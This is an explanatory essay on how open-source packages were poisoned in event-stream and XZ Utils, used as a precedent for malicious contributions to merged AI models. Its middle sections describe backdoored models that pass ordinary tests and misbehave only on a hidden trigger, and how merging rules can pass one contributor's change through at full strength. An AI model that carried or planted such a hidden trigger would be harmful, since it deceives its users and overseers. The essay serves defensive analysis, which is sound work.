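# Compromised open-source packages as a precedent for poisoned contributions to merged AI models

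## How shared packages and merged models are built from other people's work

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Most programs now include a good deal of it as packages, which are units of reusable code published under a name and version number. A package might parse dates or compress files. The people who rely on a package have usually never met its maintainer, and attackers occasionally exploit this reliance on strangers to send harmful code to everyone who uses the package. Publicly known cases include event-stream, a JavaScript package that its author handed to a stranger in 2018; XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in which a contributor planted a backdoor after earning trust over two years; and the package hijacks of 2025 and 2026.

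AI models can also be built from other people's work through model merging, in which a developer downloads several models that different people trained, combines their numerical weights arithmetically, and publishes the result as a new model. The developer then faces the same risk that package users have faced for years, that one of the contributors may mean harm. There is a long, detailed record of this happening with packages, but the evidence for merged models comes largely from experiments.

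### From a repository to a user's machine

A package starts as source code in a repository, which stores the past versions of every file and a history of the changes. In *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2021) describes how people contribute to that code. A contributor submits a patch, a single self-contained change, as a pull request. The maintainers, a small group with the right to accept changes, review the patch and run automated tests to check that whatever worked before still works. They then merge the patch or reject it.

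Maintainers have little time to review contributions. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) points out that, with language models, a pull request now takes very little effort to produce. Many projects complain of a wave of poor machine-written pull requests, and some now refuse all outside contributions.

Most users install a release artifact rather than code taken directly from the repository. A maintainer builds this archive from the source and uploads it to a registry, a public service such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The archive often contains files that the repository lacks. These are usually innocent, such as scripts generated by build tools or machine code compiled from the source. Registries generally do not rebuild the archive to check that it matches the source, so someone who has read all the code in a project's repository may not have read what users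 run. Those who can upload a release may also be different people from those who can accept patches.

The publisher of a package chooses each release's version number, which determines who receives the release. Under the usual convention, semantic versioning, a number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. The last part goes up for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature that leaves old uses intact, and the first part for a change that may break old uses. A programmer who wants the package writes down its name and a range of acceptable versions. When a programmer adds version 2.4.1 through npm, the default range runs from 2.4.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. If the maintainer then publishes 2.4.2, a fresh installation will fetch it without anyone on the receiving side making a decision. Security fixes reach thousands of programs quickly for this reason, and a harmful release can spread the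 same way if its number falls inside the range.

Many projects delay new package versions with a lock file, which lists the exact versions in use and stays fixed until someone refreshes it. The delay gives other people time to notice problems, but it protects only the project that keeps the file, and only until the next refresh.

Packages also have their own dependencies. Suppose a program names five packages, each of those names five more, and each of those another five, with no overlap. Installing the program brings in 155 packages, of which the programmer chose five. The other 150 are transitive dependencies, each with a version range that some other maintainer wrote. A programmer who picks a package therefore accepts the judgment of its maintainer, of the maintainers further down the tree, and of anyone to whom one of them later hands control of a package.

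### Weights, task vectors and one number worked through

A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which determine how it responds to an input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's outputs fit the training data. The first and most expensive round produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on narrower material, such as medical questions or computer code, and adjusts the same weights a little further. Because fine-tuning is comparatively cheap, people can make many variants of one base model. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 10,000 variants of a single language model, BERT, on the model hub Hugging Face alone.

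Ilharco and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for combining such descendants in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Take a fine-tuned model and subtract the base model from it, weight by weight. The list of differences is the task vector. Adding it back to the base returns the fine-tuned model, and adding several task vectors to the same base gives a model that can do several of the tasks, now and then better than the separate models could. The general formula is

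merged weights = base weights + the sum of (coefficient × task vector)

with one coefficient for each contribution, as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also writes it. The person doing the merge picks the coefficients. Plain averaging of *n* models amounts to giving each a coefficient of 1/*n*, while task arithmetic commonly uses a fixed 0.3, according to Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*.

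*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), attributes the success of merging mostly to the models' shared base. Two networks that start from different random numbers can learn the same skill with their internal units in a different order, so averaging the weights at the same position mixes unrelated values. Fine-tuning from a common base preserves the order. It also keeps the models' weights close together, which limits how much averaging can increase the error. For two models, the loss (the measure of error) of the averaged model exceeds the average of their two losses by at most *L*/8 times the squared distance between them, where *L* measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change as the weights change.

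Averaging specialist models can produce a broken model when the specialists have had long additional training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged specialist versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. The original model scored 31.3 overall on their tests, and the average of lightly trained specialists scored 36.9. When the specialists had first been trained at length on large specialised datasets, the average scored 6.5.

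Now take one weight out of the billions. In the base model it is 1.00. Three people fine-tune the base, and in their versions the same weight comes out as 1.10, 0.98 and 1.30. The task vectors at this position are 0.10, −0.02 and 0.30. With coefficients of one third, the merged weight is

1.00 + ⅓(0.10) + ⅓(−0.02) + ⅓(0.30) = 1.00 + 0.38/3 ≈ 1.127.

Only the total of 0.38 enters the result, and any other three contributions with that total give the same answer.

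| First model | Second model | Third model | Sum of task vectors | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 1.127 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.127 |
| 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.127 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.68 | 0.38 | 1.127 |

In the second row, only one person contributed to the change. In the fourth, the first contributor made a large change in the opposite direction. Someone with only the base and the merged file cannot tell these histories apart, because there is one equation with three unknowns. If they also have the coefficients and two of the three source models, they can recover the third by subtraction, but that information has to come from outside the merged file. A code repository's history, by contrast, links each surviving line to the patch that introduced it.

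Selective methods filter the changes before combining them. TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge") first discards the smallest changes in each task vector. It then determines whether the remaining changes to each weight on balance raise or lower that weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, TIES would drop the −0.02 and average 0.10 and 0.30. The merged weight would be 1.20 if both changes survive the trimming and the method adds the average at full strength.

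### Who merges models, and why

Hobbyists took up merging early because it needs almost no equipment. Many of them use mergekit, a tool that Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) describe in *Arcee's MergeKit*. The user writes a short configuration file with the names of the models, the method and its settings. The program loads only the pieces it needs at each step, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. By 2024 people had used it to merge thousands of models. In one demonstration, Goddard and colleagues combined a medical model with a general chat model from the same base. The best merge scored 39.2 on questions from the US medical licensing examination, where its two parents had scored 38.4 and 35.9, and it also slightly outscored the chat model on a test of general knowledge. The margins are small, but they required no additional training. Song and Zheng report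 that merges of this sort have at times reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. mergekit also drafts a description page for the new model, which the uploader can edit before publishing.

Laboratories merge models for organisational reasons as much as technical ones. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built the 375-billion-parameter flagship model described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) by training five specialists from one checkpoint and merging them. The specialists covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. Separate teams could work on separate computing clusters, and a failure in one domain could not spread to the others during training. The merge took a few minutes. On a test of banking tasks, the starting model scored 11.0, the tool-use specialist 24.0,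 and the merged model 19.5. On a web-search test, the merged model scored 68.1, compared with 62.5 for the search specialist.

The same team found that when only one of *K* specialists has changed a weight, averaging over all of them shrinks the change to 1/*K* of its size. For most of the network's parts, the team therefore used a rule that averages only over the specialists that changed the weight, so a change made by a single specialist passes into the merged model at full strength. In the second row of the table, plain averaging gives 1.127 and this rule gives 1.38. The rule is sensible when the specialists come from colleagues in one laboratory, but when they come from strangers, a harmful change made by only one of them could also pass through at full strength.

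Companies have adopted model merging for their own products, with mixed results. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate model that combines three separately trained experts, because long training in any one domain had damaged the model's general abilities. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), on customer-support models, reports that merging several specialists worked less well than training one model on all the tasks together, and that going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score. Merging a specialist with its own base model in equal parts restored much of its ability on other tasks while slightly weakening it in its speciality.

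Other projects combine contributions from organisations that cannot share their data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model and lets each data owner train an extra module, called an expert, alongside a frozen copy of it. The finished system is a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each fragment of text to the modules that suit it. The modules stay separate, so the operator can remove one and with it all influence of that owner's data. The combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41 per cent in relative terms over 31 tasks. Several of the "closed" datasets were stand-ins that the researchers assembled from public text, such as news pages and Reddit posts, so the result helps in judging the engineering but is little help in predicting how real institutions would behave as contributors.

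Much of the FlexOlmo work took place at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that a Danish national project has adapted the design with hospitals, universities and public bodies in mind. The Danish version, FlexMoRE, replaces most of the full-size experts with much smaller add-ons. It outperforms a baseline of full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters, which makes it small enough for ordinary hardware. Ai2 has two other successors to FlexOlmo. In one of them, EMO, the experts develop their specialities during training, whereas FlexOlmo's builders had to define them beforehand.

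The other successor, BAR, described by Morrison and colleagues, extends the approach to the later stages of training, where a model learns to follow instructions, call tools and refuse unsafe requests. It scored 49.1 on the tests where simple averaging scored 36.9. But the later stages also change layers that all the experts share, and BAR averages those layers across the experts. Removing an expert would leave its contribution in the averaged layers, so removal is not quite as clean as in FlexOlmo.

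### Contributions to a model as patches

The comparison between merging and open-source development comes from within machine learning. In 2021 Raffel complained that popular base models stayed unchanged after release until something better replaced them, and asked what Python would look like if its developers had stopped after the first version. Raffel proposed adopting the practices of open-source development for models. Each contribution would be a patch, ideally one that changes few weights. In earlier work, Raffel and two co-authors had matched ordinary training while updating as few as 0.5 per cent of a model's weights. Merging methods would reconcile patches made in parallel. Models would carry semantic version numbers and could declare dependencies on modules, as packages do.

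Raffel illustrates this with an invented language model, CLAMP, which a university with little computing power releases as version 1.0.0. Two other organisations improve it independently, and the maintainers merge both updates into version 1.0.1. Researchers elsewhere find that language models struggle with the English of non-native speakers and write a test for this problem, which the maintainers adopt. Another group proposes a way to shrink the model, but the maintainers reject the change because the new test shows that it makes the model worse at handling non-native speakers' English.

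Kandpal and colleagues have built some of the tools for developing models collaboratively. They extended Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, so that it can store successive versions of a model, merge updates from different contributors and list the groups of weights that differ between versions. A maintainer can see that a contributor has changed a particular matrix in a particular layer, but cannot tell from the numbers what the change does, which makes it harder to review than a patch written in a programming language the maintainer can read.

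Vetting therefore depends on testing, and a model is harder to test than a program. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, the version of his proposal published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, Raffel cites the software researcher Christian Kästner's remark that the difficulty is judging whether a model is "acceptable", since there is often no fixed standard for calling it "correct". The 2021 essay's discussion of vetting covers performance, social bias and the cost of running the tests, but not contributors who want a model to pass the tests and misbehave later.

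### Backdoors, and what to ask of each case

A backdoor is a hidden function or behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose. For example, a login program might let in anyone who types a certain phrase, whatever the real password is. In code, a backdoor consists of instructions. The author can disguise them or put them in a file that few people open, but anyone who reads and understands them will discover the backdoor. The harmful part of a malicious package, called its payload, is not always a backdoor. Some payloads run on every machine that installs the package.

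A backdoored model has no such lines to find. Yang and colleagues, who work with image classifiers, define it as one that handles ordinary pictures normally but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contains a trigger. They measure accuracy, the share of clean pictures that the model labels correctly, and the attack success rate, the share of pictures with the trigger that it puts in the attacker's chosen category. A backdoored model can score well on accuracy, which is what a maintainer's tests would measure. A maintainer who does not know the trigger has no direct way to compute the attack success rate.

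Three questions help compare a poisoned package with a poisoned model. The first is whether people trusted a long-standing maintainer, a helpful newcomer, the owner of an account, or merely a file with many downloads, and why. The second is what a reviewer could have seen, which for a package depends on whether anyone compared the release artifact with the source, and for a model on what tests and a list of changed weights can show. The third is how the payload stayed hidden, or stayed in use after somebody had found it. For packages, the answer often involves version ranges and lock files that nobody has refreshed, while for models it may involve copies and merges whose makers never recorded what went into them.

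## event-stream, 2018: a package handed to a stranger

event-stream is a small JavaScript toolkit for handling data that arrives piece by piece. Dominic Tarr wrote it in 2011, decided within about a year that its design was wrong, and later wrote two replacements. Other programmers took it up after he had moved on, largely because a popular build tool called Gulp used it in its examples, and by 2018 it had about two million downloads a week. Tarr by then had 422 packages on npm. In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise* (2018), a podcast interview, he described his maintenance of this one as "basically ignoring it".

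Around the start of September 2018, a GitHub user called right9ctrl emailed Tarr and offered to spend a few hours a week on the package. Nobody had offered before. Tarr accepted at once and gave right9ctrl permission to change the code and publish releases on npm.

*A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), from the security company Snyk, traces the following weeks day by day. On 4 and 5 September right9ctrl made harmless changes, updating some dependencies, adding examples and releasing version 3.3.5. On 9 September right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which added a new dependency, flatmap-stream. Someone using the name Antonio Macias had put flatmap-stream on npm a month earlier, and it was still harmless. The addition was plausible because a user had asked for such a function in 2015 and Tarr had replied that he would accept a contribution. On 16 September right9ctrl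 removed flatmap-stream and released version 4.0.0. The malicious version of flatmap-stream, 0.1.1, came out on 5 October. npm removed the package on 26 November, 78 days after it had become a dependency and 52 days after the payload appeared.

Accounts differ on some dates. SecurityWeek agrees with Snyk on when right9ctrl added and removed the dependency. Ars Technica dates version 3.3.6 to 8 September, possibly because of time zones, and *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in CNCF's catalogue of such attacks, dates it to 4 September. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) gives 5 October in its abstract as the day a user announced the problem, but its timeline dates the payload to that day and the announcement to 20 November.

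That study puts the number of packages that depended on event-stream at "more than 1500", the CNCF entry at over 1,600 and Snyk's post-mortem at 3,931. Hillel Wayne's *STAMPing on event-stream* (2019) counts almost 4,000, including packages that used event-stream through another package, which may explain the gap. Estimates of downloads during the attack range from 8 million to 12 million, but downloads are a poor measure of the harm because the payload did nothing on nearly all the machines it reached.

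The accounts also disagree about how right9ctrl won Tarr's trust. According to CNCF, right9ctrl made a series of useful contributions before the handover. In Tarr's recollection and Snyk's timeline, the handover came first, so one friendly email was enough. Users were trusting Tarr, because the project stayed on his GitHub page while right9ctrl decided what to publish. Wayne explains that GitHub had blocked a full transfer of the repository because right9ctrl already had a copy of it.

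### How the payload travelled

The target was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet made by the company BitPay. Copay's developers had not chosen event-stream. They used a package called npm-run-all, which used ps-tree, which used event-stream, which for a week in September listed flatmap-stream. ps-tree accepted any release of event-stream numbered 3.3.x, and event-stream 3.3.6 accepted any bug fix to flatmap-stream 0.1.0. A fresh installation therefore fetched different things on different dates:

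| From | A project that accepts 3.3.x | A project that asks for 4.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | 3.3.5, without flatmap-stream | Not yet released |
| 9 September | 3.3.6, with harmless flatmap-stream 0.1.0 | Not yet released |
| 16 September | 3.3.6, with harmless flatmap-stream 0.1.0 | 4.0.0, without flatmap-stream |
| 5 October | 3.3.6, with malicious flatmap-stream 0.1.1 | 4.0.0, without flatmap-stream |

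Removing the dependency in version 4.0.0 did not protect projects on version 3, because their version ranges excluded 4.0.0. But it did make event-stream look clean, since the newest release had been free of flatmap-stream for 19 days when the payload was released. People who used event-stream directly and monitored it would probably have moved to 4.0.0. The payload mainly reached people who depended on event-stream indirectly and who, as Wayne points out, were likely to assume that ps-tree's maintainers were checking.

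Those maintainers would have had little to check, because event-stream itself did not change on 5 October. A reviewer who had read version 3.3.6 and its new dependency, flatmap-stream, in September would have approved harmless code. The version range then allowed a different release of flatmap-stream to be installed without anyone having to approve it.

The date Copay took in the payload is less clear. According to Wayne, its developers accidentally updated all their npm dependencies on 25 September while trying to upgrade one component, and released the result on 1 October. The malicious version did not exist on either date. The September update could have brought in event-stream 3.3.6, but a later installation or update must have fetched the payload.

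### Why reviewers saw nothing

JavaScript developers often publish a second copy of their code in minified form, with the spacing removed and the names shortened, so that web browsers can download it faster. People rarely read minified code. The readable copy of flatmap-stream was harmless, and so was the minified copy on GitHub, but the minified copy in the npm release had extra code at the end. Anyone who reviewed the package on GitHub was reading a different file from the one users ran.

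The extra code was a loader for harmful instructions in another file, which was encrypted and disguised as sample data for the package's tests. The XZ attacker used the same hiding place. The decryption key was a line of text from Copay's project. In any other project, decryption failed and the loader stopped without an error message. Inside Copay, it continued only when the developers were building a version for release. It then added code to the finished app, and that code ran on customers' devices.

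Anyone who tested flatmap-stream in a different project would have seen it work normally, and anyone who found the encrypted text could not have read it without the key. According to Snyk, a GitHub user called maths22 eventually recovered the key by trying the descriptions of npm packages one after another. This search was possible because the key was public text and there was a list of candidates to try, which someone looking for an unknown trigger in a model's weights may not have.

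### What the attacker took

Copay versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 shipped with the malicious code. Copay's developers first said no public release contained it, but npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) includes their correction. The code looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin, then worth roughly half a million dollars, or more than 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, a related currency. It sent those accounts' private keys, which are enough to spend the money, to a server in Malaysia. Arvanitis and colleagues found that it also sent some account details regardless of the balance.

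Copay told its users to assume that the attacker had their keys, and to install version 5.2.0, create a new wallet and send their money to it. Restoring the old wallet from its backup phrase would not have helped, because that would have restored the same keys.

It is uncertain whether anyone lost money. In an early statement quoted by SC Magazine, BitPay said it was still investigating whether the attack had reached any Copay users. BitPay later described the code as "trying to capture" private keys, without mentioning a theft. Tarr told his interviewers that the attack had failed completely. Arvanitis and colleagues write that it succeeded and directly affected several users, but they give no amount and no evidence that coins were stolen.

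### A warning message gives it away

On 29 October a developer named Jayden Seric reported an odd message from nodemon, a tool that restarts a program whenever its code changes. Under the newest version of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, nodemon had started printing a warning that something was calling an outdated decryption function. Other users confirmed the warning in the discussion, *Deprecation warning at start*, and one posted a trace that led to flatmap-stream's minified file. This part of the attack was visible outside Copay because the loader attempted the decryption in every project.

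For three weeks nobody worked out what the message meant. On 20 November Ayrton Sparling, who used the name FallingSnow, followed the trace, found what looked like a disguised payload, and raised the alarm on event-stream's GitHub page. Snyk thought that without the warning the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time. Copay's own developers had missed the message because their app ran on Electron, a framework that kept such warnings out of their usual debugging tools.

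The package stayed on npm for another six days. People had written to npm by 22 November at the latest, according to Wayne, but the instructions for reporting a malicious package were contradictory, the reporting form was faulty, and it was the week of Thanksgiving. npm says it was notified on the morning of 26 November. The story reached the programmers' forum Hacker News that day, and npm removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6.

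A few weeks after handing over event-stream, Tarr gave up his publishing rights to about 340 old packages at once. He transferred many of them to an account whose password he deliberately forgot. Where a package already had another publisher, as event-stream did, he just removed himself. He told Changelog that if he had kept his rights, he would have withdrawn the bad version himself and the affair would probably never have made the news.

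### Which defences would have worked

Arvanitis and colleagues considered how each of the common defences would have fared. They reasoned from the code and the timeline without running the tools on the package, so their verdicts are informed guesses.

Static analysis examines code without running it. They think it unlikely that this alone would have caught the attack, because the harmful part was encrypted and people usually run such tools on the public source, which was clean. Dynamic analysis runs the code and watches what it does. They consider it "highly unlikely" that this would have worked, because the payload activated only in a release build of Copay on the live Bitcoin network.

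They may underrate static analysis a little. A scan of the npm release could not have shown what the encrypted text did, but it might have flagged that a stream utility was decrypting something. Wayne argues that suspicious code is much easier to recognise than malicious code. Such a flag would have given a reviewer a reason to open the minified file, which is roughly what the warning from nodemon did by accident.

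Sandboxing restricts what code can do while it runs. Arvanitis and colleagues doubt that a sandbox around the whole application would have helped, because the operating system cannot distinguish between packages in a program, and the attack worked by changing a file the program was allowed to change. A sandbox around each package is more promising. flatmap-stream only had to transform data in memory, so a rule denying it access to files would probably have stopped the attack, even if nobody had found the payload or known the target.

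In the interview, Tarr similarly proposed a list of permissions for every package. His interviewers objected that an attacker who controls a package can ask for more permissions in the next release, and that most users will click to accept. Tarr conceded that most would, but thought that the makers of a Bitcoin wallet could reasonably review their whole dependency tree and decide what each package needed. Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, used event-stream as an example of code with access to far more than it needed, and described isolating dependencies as still too difficult and rarely done.

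Arvanitis and colleagues also favour a more unusual defence, in which a tool feeds inputs to a package, infers from the outputs what it does, and writes a clean replacement. The replacement lacks the hidden behaviour because the tool never observes it. Nikos Vasilakis, one of the study's four authors, also co-wrote the 2021 paper they cite for this technique, so the endorsement is not quite independent. The defence is also most plausible for a package as simple as flatmap-stream. Arvanitis and colleagues think tools that strip out unused code might have removed the payload too.

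Lists of known vulnerabilities did not help against an attack that nobody had reported. Locking every dependency to an exact version might have delayed the payload only until Copay's next update, and would also have held back security fixes. BitPay locked Copay's dependencies anyway, starting with version 5.3.1. Apart from security patches, it updated them only for major releases, which usually left more than a month for review. It also limited the internet addresses that the app could contact. Wayne thinks this limit would have stopped the 2018 attack, though not every attack from inside the app.

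Another check is to rebuild each package from source and compare the result with the published file. This would have exposed the extra code in flatmap-stream, because the npm release did not match the public source. Tarr recommended this check and pointed to Debian, a Linux distribution that had spent years making its builds repeatable. Cox (2025) explains in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that this takes work because details such as the time or the machine's name easily get into the output, making two builds of the same source differ. Tarr also recognized that an attacker who knew about the check could have put the malicious code in the public source, where perhaps nobody would have noticed it either.

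### Whether Tarr was to blame

Much of the anger on 26 November went to Tarr. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018), a round-up of the reactions, quotes the programmer Gary Bernhardt, who saw two camps. One camp said Tarr should not have given the package to someone he did not know. Judging by package authors' reactions, that standard seemed culturally unachievable. The other camp said the handover was fine and that people must vet all the code they run. Bernhardt thought such vetting was impossible, since a standard starter project for a web page already had about a thousand dependencies. A few people suggested using fewer dependencies, and others dismissed these people as old and slow.

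Tarr replied the same day in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018). He had written the package for fun and to learn, and had given it away because that was easy. Once the fun stops, he wrote, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package." He compared it to a restaurant job where he was promoted from dishwasher to cook and took on far more responsibility for an extra fifty cents an hour, except that a popular package brings no pay rise at all. Programmers had shared publishing rights with contributors since the early days of Node.js, and right9ctrl had seemed to be trying to help. Tarr wanted people who depend on a package to pay its maintainer or, preferably, help maintain it. He did not apologise, and later told Changelog that he had been "very determined to shirk responsibility".

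Tarr has a good case that he owed nothing to the people who used his code. He had made them no promise, and most of them had arrived after he lost interest. His decision to hand over the publishing rights is harder to defend. Thousands of projects had version ranges that would accept the next 3.3.x release from whoever held those rights, so he also gave the new holder standing permission to put code into those projects, and nobody told their maintainers.

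Critics asked why Tarr had not declared the package abandoned. Anyone who wanted to continue it could then have published a copy under a new name, known as a fork, and earned a reputation for it. The interviewers gave a Ruby example, in which CanCan's author stopped work on it and other people started CanCanCan. Tarr agreed that something like this would have been better, and said he might have refused if right9ctrl had written a month later. He also pointed out that an attacker could publish the fork, and that users who had just learned their package was abandoned might be glad to find it. But those users would have to choose the fork, because no existing version range leads to a package with a different name, so right9ctrl would have started with no users.

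Wayne thinks looking for someone to blame is a distraction. Copay had about 2,700 dependencies, and by his rough count 1,700 people managed them. Requiring maintainers to choose successors carefully works only if none of those people ever makes a mistake, and it doesn't protect against stolen accounts. Auditing is also unreliable, because hardly anyone reads the 201st update as closely as the first. He suggests that npm could have told users when a package got a new maintainer, though he doubts many would have acted on it, because right9ctrl's first changes were good.

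npm took over the event-stream package after the attack, and the repository has been closed to changes since November 2018. Its users mostly stayed. More than six years after the last release, Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* page listed 4,085 packages that depended on event-stream and nearly 14.8 million downloads in a month.

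## XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024: a contributor who earned trust over two years

Lasse Collin designed the file format of the XZ Utils compression tools between 2005 and 2008 with help from a few others, then maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. Linux came to rely on it. Package installers on Debian and Red Hat systems use it, and the Linux kernel can use it to unpack itself at startup. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils.

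On 24 February 2024, a co-maintainer called Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, which contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have allowed anyone with a secret key to run commands on a server without logging in. Unlike Dominic Tarr, who handed event-stream to a stranger after one email, XZ maintainer Lasse Collin had worked with Jia Tan for more than two years, and nearly everything Jia Tan contributed in that time was sound.

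### From first patch to co-maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) starts on 29 October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a first patch, which added a small settings file for text editors. Other harmless patches followed, and on 7 February 2022 Collin merged some of Jia Tan's code for the first time.

In late April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Collin had not merged one of Jia Tan's patches. Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote, "It's clear that my resources are too limited." He added that Jia Tan had been helping him off the list and might take on a bigger role.

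In June the messages got harsher. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems. He added that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy, said that the community wanted more, and suggested that Collin hand over either the main version or the Java one. On 29 June Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

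Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, false identities that one person or group uses to look like several people. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that some of the complainants had Proton Mail accounts whose encryption keys dated from the day of their first post or a few days earlier. A user can replace the key on an old account, so these dates don't prove that the accounts were new. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, finds similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages from Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan.

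Cox thinks the pressure on Collin worked. It may have, but Collin had named Jia Tan as a likely helper on 19 May, nearly three weeks before Kumar called for a new maintainer. Jia Tan's work may have already persuaded him, and the complaints may only have hurried him. Collin has not published the private conversations that would settle this.

Between November 2022 and January 2024 Jia Tan acquired one responsibility after another:

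| Date | What Jia Tan could now do |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Receive bug reports, through an address shared with Collin |
| By 30 December 2022 | Put changes into the repository directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Build and publish a release, version 5.4.2 |
| 20 March 2023 | Receive the bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service |
| 19 January 2024 | Control the project's web page |

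These dates are Cox's. The fullest academic reconstruction, Przymus and Durieux's *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), dates Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022. It also says Jia Tan set up the project's GitHub organisation that month, whereas Cox says Jia Tan joined it in October. Collin always kept some control of the project. His page about the incident, *XZ Utils backdoor* (2024), explains that Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub, and that only Collin had access to the project's older website and the repositories there.

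People outside a project also trust its maintainers. In June 2023 a newcomer called Hans Jansen offered patches that let XZ choose between versions of a function as it starts, for a small gain in speed. The backdoor later depended on this feature. In July Jia Tan asked Google to switch the feature off in OSS-Fuzz, which feeds programs malformed input to find bugs. According to Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, software at Google detected that the request came from a listed contact for XZ and labelled it ready to merge, and approval quickly followed. Cox allows that the request may have been innocent in itself, because the feature did conflict with one of Google's tests.

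### What the honest work looked like

Przymus and Durieux classified the lines that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches, announced releases and answered users' questions, and interacted with the community more than Collin did. Przymus and Durieux counted eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the repository), all from 2024.

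After the discovery, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's changes one at a time. His *XZ Utils review notes* (2024) mostly consist of the word "OK". Some entries record a bug that he or Jia Tan later fixed, or an addition that Collin had found pointless but accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting. A large reworking of the decompression code was added to XZ Utils in February 2024, the month of the attack. Jia Tan had written it at Collin's request, and Collin judged it good.

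Jia Tan also contributed to other projects, including libarchive, a library for reading archive files. In November 2021, Jia Tan changed libarchive so that it no longer filtered control characters out of some error messages. The project accepted the change and reversed it after the XZ disclosure. Tavis Ormandy, replying to that disclosure, thought the change was minor but a bit suspicious given what had come out. Lins and colleagues leave open whether it was related to XZ.

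Collin had little reason to suspect Jia Tan, because he had read Jia Tan's code for two years and it had done what it appeared to do. Przymus and Durieux conclude that an attacker of this kind is often indistinguishable from a keen and skilled volunteer, and that a maintainer who suspects every such volunteer will drive away the help the project needs.

### Half in the repository, half in the release

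On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added files containing a disguised backdoor to XZ's test data. As *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) explains, a change to the program's own source code would have been obvious. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to check that it handles them properly, and nobody can read such files by eye. According to a note in the folder that predated Jia Tan's involvement, people had made many of them by hand, byte by byte, so there was no better source to inspect.

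The files may not have tested anything. Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. Collin wrote in his notes that the test script picks up whatever is in the folder, so it would at least have tried to decompress each file.

The files were harmless on their own. An altered copy of a common build script unpacked them and built the backdoor into the library. This script was in the release archive that Jia Tan built, signed and uploaded by hand, but not in the repository. It was normal for a release archive to include a script that the repository lacked. GitHub also generated archives directly from the repository, without the script, so users could download two archives with the same version number from the same page, and only Jia Tan's would produce a backdoor.

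flatmap-stream had hidden its payload in a similar gap, and a rebuild from its public source would have exposed the extra code. With XZ that check would have worked only if it started from the repository. Lins and colleagues point out that a build from a compromised archive can be perfectly repeatable, in which case everyone who repeats it gets the same backdoored library and the results match.

Distributions, the organisations that assemble complete Linux systems, often started from such archives. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates from the repository. They could not establish where the code came from for 9, and the rest used handmade archives or some separate channel. They suggest that hosting sites build release archives in a public, automated step, or that distributions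 take the source straight from the repository. Arch Linux switched to the repository source for XZ on 28 March 2024, the day Freund privately reported the backdoor.

Some projects require a second person to approve every change. Under that rule, Collin would have reviewed XZ's test files, but he would have seen a plausible addition to a folder of unreadable files. He would not have reviewed the handmade archive, because it never passed through the repository.

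Review of readable code also failed, on a smaller scale. In late February, Jia Tan slipped a stray character into a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The check then always reported that Landlock was missing, so XZ would run without it. The character was visible in the repository. The record lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo.

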